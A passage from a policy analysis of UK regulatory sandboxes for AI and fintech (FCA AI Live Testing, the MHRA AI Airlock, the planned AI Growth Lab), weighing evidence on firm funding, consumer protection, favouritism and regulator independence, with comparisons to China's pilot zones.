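AI Live Testing has attracted much larger companies. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. In April 2026, the FCA announced a second group of eight, including Barclays, UBS and the credit reporting company Experian. They are testing uses such as investment support, payments by AI agents, and checks for money laundering. Advai, a London company that evaluates AI systems, provides technical help. The trials were due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027.

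The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), which draws on 67 responses, explains why even a large bank with its own lawyers might need a regulator's help. Many companies reported that their AI prototypes worked technically but never reached customers, partly because they were unsure about the rules. Some senior managers feared personal consequences if a system failed, since nobody had defined the "reasonable steps" they had to take to control it. Other respondents could not get enough information from their model suppliers.

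Respondents also asked whether 90 per cent accuracy is enough or they need 95. No single figure suits every use, because some errors do more harm than others. If a bank's assistant is 90 per cent accurate, it gets 100 of every 1,000 questions wrong. That might be tolerable if customers asked about branch opening hours, but not if they asked whether to cash in a pension. In a live trial, the bank and the regulator can examine which answers were wrong and what customers did next.

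The FCA has promised to avoid new regulations for AI and to rely on its existing framework. AI Live Testing is therefore mostly a way to work out how the existing rules apply to AI. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* also allow individual guidance, waivers and modified requirements where appropriate.

### The AI Airlock

The MHRA created the Airlock because AI raises questions that are hard to answer under rules for traditional medical technologies, according to its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*. The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and produced four case studies. The second phase ended in March 2026 and worked with seven technologies, including software that writes up clinical notes, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

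Under the terms in the MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort*, companies could join the pilot for free but had to pay for their own studies and obtain their own data. A small company without a hospital partner might therefore have found it hard to take part.

The second phase dealt with AI diagnostic tools, software that changes after approval, and devices whose uses expand, according to an MHRA press release. Software changes are a problem because a developer may want to update a model every few weeks, while a full review takes much longer. One solution is for the developer and the regulator to agree in advance which changes the developer can make without a new review. For the medical assistant, this might let the developer improve the questions about symptoms but require a new review before the software handled a second drug.

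Software is difficult to regulate when its uses expand. For example, an update might let a note-taking program suggest a diagnosis as well as record the consultation. The program would look the same to the doctor, but suggesting a diagnosis is riskier than taking notes.

According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the companies carried out all the tests, analysed the results and wrote the case studies, while the regulator helped frame the questions and advised on methods. This saves the regulator money, but it means that much of the evidence about a product comes from the company that wants to sell it. The MHRA states that the case studies are not its policy, and it draws its own conclusions in a separate programme report.

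The Airlock tests devices against current regulation, so it would not help the medical assistant if a law allowed only people to prescribe. It mainly produces knowledge for regulators and other developers. That knowledge is more useful to outsiders than an EU exit report, which the company can keep private.

The MHRA has passed the findings to a national commission that advises it on new rules for AI in healthcare. The commission started work in September 2025, according to the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025). On 23 November 2026, the MHRA opened applications for a further Airlock on mental health technologies. This Airlock will build on the commission's recommendations.

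The MHRA runs the new scheme with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which evaluates treatments for the health service. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research suggesting that 37 per cent of adults have used an AI chatbot for help with their mental health. Medical device rules may cover only some of these chatbots, so many people may be using products outside a device regulator's sandbox.

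### The AI Growth Lab

The AI Growth Lab is meant for companies whose products conflict with a law that no single regulator can waive. In *AI Growth Lab* (October 2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for views on an economy-wide sandbox for AI products "that current regulation hinders". The Lab would contain separate sandboxes for particular sectors or issues and grant temporary exemptions, according to *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK. The plan Wang announced a year later is similar in this respect.

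The call for evidence closed on 7 January 2026. In the House of Lords, a minister promised that the responses would inform legislation, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Growth Lab*. In May, the government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill in the King's Speech, its annual programme of new laws. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government warned that slow regulation was undermining the UK's competitive edge and named China among the countries moving faster on market pilots.

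A member of parliament asked that month whether the government would publish a response to the call for evidence. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised further details "shortly" but did not commit to publishing one, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government does not appear to have published a full response by early December. In September, the Chancellor, John Healey, promised in HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) that the new sandbox powers would be ready to use in 2027. The Lab is therefore still a plan, more than a year after the government proposed it.

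The government's July 2026 guidance for businesses explains how the powers would work. The government would first identify a law that blocks a useful product and legislate to set up a sandbox. Companies would then apply, agree on safeguards and test their products in the live market. If the evidence was good, the government could put legislation before Parliament to make the change permanent.

If a law stopped the medical assistant from renewing prescriptions in Britain, its developer could not simply apply to the Lab for an exemption, because ministers would first have to decide that the law was worth testing and create a sandbox for prescription software. The developer's competitors could also apply to join. This process is slower than getting a waiver from the FCA, but it could change much more. It resembles Article 16 of China's Legislation Law, under which the legislature can suspend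 a provision for a trial and then revise the law.

If the medical trial succeeded but the exemption then expired, the hospitals would have to stop using software that had just proved safe. The planned exit would also prevent this, by quickly making the change to the law permanent. Carr (2026), in *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, thinks the Bill has a reasonably good chance of helping rules adapt faster, but doubts whether the government can make sandbox changes permanent quickly. He also expects the Bill to make British regulation more complex, which is a fair concern because each sandbox would add a temporary version of the law for some companies.

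The Royal Statistical Society welcomed the Lab in *What the AI Growth Lab gets right* but argued that the main barriers to using AI are a lack of skills and poorly prepared data. A hospital with disorganised patient records, for example, would gain little from an exemption. But good records would not make a banned product legal, so the Lab could still be worth having for a fairly small group of companies.

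Meanwhile, the government has continued to propose sandboxes one at a time. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) included early work on a sandbox for AI agents that defend computer networks.

### Evidence on funding and survival

Cornelli and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of whether the FCA's sandbox helps companies raise money. They looked at the first five cohorts, which entered between November 2016 and April 2019, and collected investment data from the start of 2014 to mid-2019. The FCA had accepted 118 companies from 375 applicants.

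The study compares companies that had entered the sandbox with companies that would enter later. The FCA eventually chose both groups, so the result should depend less on its ability to spot good companies. Comparing participants with other companies would be misleading, because the FCA looks for promising products. The study's approach would also suit China's pilot zones.

Companies that entered a sandbox raised about 15 per cent more capital over the next two years, or around $700,000 each. Their chance of raising any capital rose by 50 per cent, so if 10 in every 100 companies would otherwise have raised money, about 15 would do so after entering.

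Cornelli and colleagues also compared participants with companies that never entered but were similar in age, size and other characteristics. The estimated gain was almost the same, at 15.1 per cent. Of the sandbox companies, 75 per cent were still operating, against 60 per cent of the others. Participants also obtained more patents.

The sandbox seems to have reassured investors who knew little about a company. Funding rose more for small and young companies, and more of the extra money came from foreign investors and investors new to the company. Companies whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, perhaps because they needed less help with the rules. Most of the increase in funding came within a year of joining the sandbox.

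However, companies do not enter a sandbox at random times. The savings start-up might apply when its app is ready, which is also when it would look for investors, or it might postpone fundraising until the FCA accepted it. Either decision would make funding jump after entry even if the sandbox had no effect. The researchers found no link between the entry date and the company characteristics they could observe, but they acknowledge that this check is limited, since an investor who has tried the app knows things that a dataset does not contain.

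Investors might also treat acceptance by the FCA as a sign of quality, in which case entry would help firms raise money without improving their products. The stronger results for foreign and first-time investors don't rule this out, since those investors would have the most use for such a sign.

The survival figures are weaker evidence than the funding figures. They depend on comparing participants with companies that never entered, and the FCA may have seen strengths in the participants that the researchers could not account for. A better comparison would use the 257 applicants that did not get in, particularly those that came close. The FCA does not publish their names, but it could give them to researchers in confidence.

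Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) studied the sandbox's effect on the wider industry in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*. They found evidence of positive externalities, or benefits to those who did not take part. This makes it less likely that the sandbox only moved funding from other start-ups to participants.

The FCA's own figures are more recent but harder to interpret. Its preliminary research found that about 71 per cent of past participants were still active in September 2026. The research had no comparison group, and the figure combines companies that entered in 2016 with recent ones that have had little time to fail. It also counts companies that have abandoned their sandbox product and now sell something else. The FCA is still studying how many of the original products survived.

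### Evidence on customers and rules

Researchers know much less about the sandbox's effects on customers. Cornelli and colleagues considered it too early to measure the effects on consumers or competition, and Allen later found in a review that the public benefit was still unproven. In its November 2026 account of its innovation services, the FCA reported that 64 per cent of proposed products had a retail element, but gave no figures for complaints, losses or compensation. The FCA does not insure customers of sandbox companies.

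Those figures would be useful, but small trials can miss serious problems. Suppose the savings app has a fault that loses the money of one customer in every thousand. In a trial with 300 customers, there is about a 74 per cent chance that nobody would be affected. The app would probably leave the sandbox with the fault undetected, and if it later had a million customers, about a thousand would lose their savings. A regulator therefore needs to keep monitoring a product after the trial, and to test in isolation for faults that are too rare to appear in it.

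The sandboxes have given regulators evidence to use in writing new rules. The FCA tested proposed requirements with a group of companies that planned to issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. Of the sandbox uses the FCA has described, this is probably the best, because the FCA can still easily correct a bad requirement before imposing it. The Airlock has also provided evidence for new rules through its contribution to the national commission.

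It is harder to show that the rules improved as a result, because a regulator might have reached the same decision after an ordinary consultation. To find out, it could record before a trial what it intended to require, explain afterwards what the trial changed, and check the number of complaints a few years later. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) includes lessons from an independent evaluation of the pilot. That is a start, but an evaluation of how well a programme ran cannot show whether patients are safer.

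### Favouritism, closeness and the official badge

The funding results make the complaint about unfair advantage more serious. If the sandbox helps a company raise 15 per cent more capital, an equally good rival that the FCA turned away is worse off. The FCA accepted fewer than one in three applicants between 2016 and 2019.

The FCA can reasonably reply that its criteria are public and that the sandbox is open to companies of all sizes. A participant also needs the authorisation its business requires, so it is still regulated. But without reasons or an appeal, a rejected company cannot tell whether the FCA applied its criteria fairly. Giving every applicant a short explanation would take little work.

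AI Live Testing raises the same issue for established companies. Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, has been in both groups. A large company that gets the regulator's advice twice could gain a lead over a small competitor that never applied. The FCA has promised a public report on good and poor practice with AI, which would help share the lessons.

A regulator can also grow too close to the companies in its sandbox. The case officer spends months helping a start-up succeed, and the regulator must later decide whether to authorise or punish it. An official who helped design the savings app's trial might be slow to admit that it has gone badly. The evidence on funding does not show whether this has happened, because it measures how companies did, not how strictly the FCA treated them.

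One remedy is to separate the people who run trials from those who supervise companies, as respondents to the FCA's proposal for AI Live Testing wanted. Complete separation would be a mistake because supervisors need to know if customers are losing money. The sandbox team could tell supervisors about cases of actual harm but not minor faults, so companies would still have a reason to be open.

Customers and investors may mistake a place in the sandbox for official approval. The FCA tells applicants that it cannot endorse their business proposals, but it publishes the names of the companies it accepts, and investors seem to respond. They have some reason to, since the FCA has looked at each company's test plan and safeguards. However, it has not yet seen whether the product works.

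Professional investors can find out what acceptance into the sandbox means, but ordinary savers probably won't. The FCA could require participants to tell customers that they are taking part in a trial, and ban participants from advertising their sandbox status. Yizhuang may need similar rules, since a "digital artist card" looks even more like a licence than sandbox status does.

### Independent regulators and a planning agency

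The FCA and the MHRA already regulated their industries when they opened their sandboxes. A savings start-up knows to apply to the FCA, which can waive certain rules and later grant the full licence. The NDRC has announced sandboxes for fields in which other agencies hold most of these powers, so a Chinese start-up would have to wait for the right ministry to act.

Independence also matters at the end of a trial. The NDRC's job is to promote growth, and it would be judging the results of a programme it had announced itself. A financial or medical regulator has more reason to stop a harmful product, because people will blame it if customers lose money or patients get hurt. Fear of blame can also make a regulator too cautious. People rarely blame it for a useful product that never appeared, so it may not open a sandbox unless somebody pushes it.

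The Regulating for Growth Bill would give British ministers powers to steer how regulators pursue growth, according to City AM's *Ministers to be handed ‘statutory powers’ to steer regulator’s growth agenda*. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King’s Speech 2026 briefing* (2026) quotes the government as insisting that regulators will keep their operational independence and put their core duties first. Steering regulators towards growth could conflict with these commitments if, for example, a minister wanted delivery robots on the streets before the safety regulator was satisfied.

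A central body is useful for products that cross sectors. About a third of recent applications to the FCA's innovation services did not fit a single traditional category. The FCA can handle a product that combines payments and digital assets, but it could not run a trial of a medical assistant that also lent patients money for treatment. The AI Growth Lab would bring several regulators together for such products. The NDRC is well placed to do the same in China, provided the health and financial regulators decide who enters their parts of the trial and when it has to stop.
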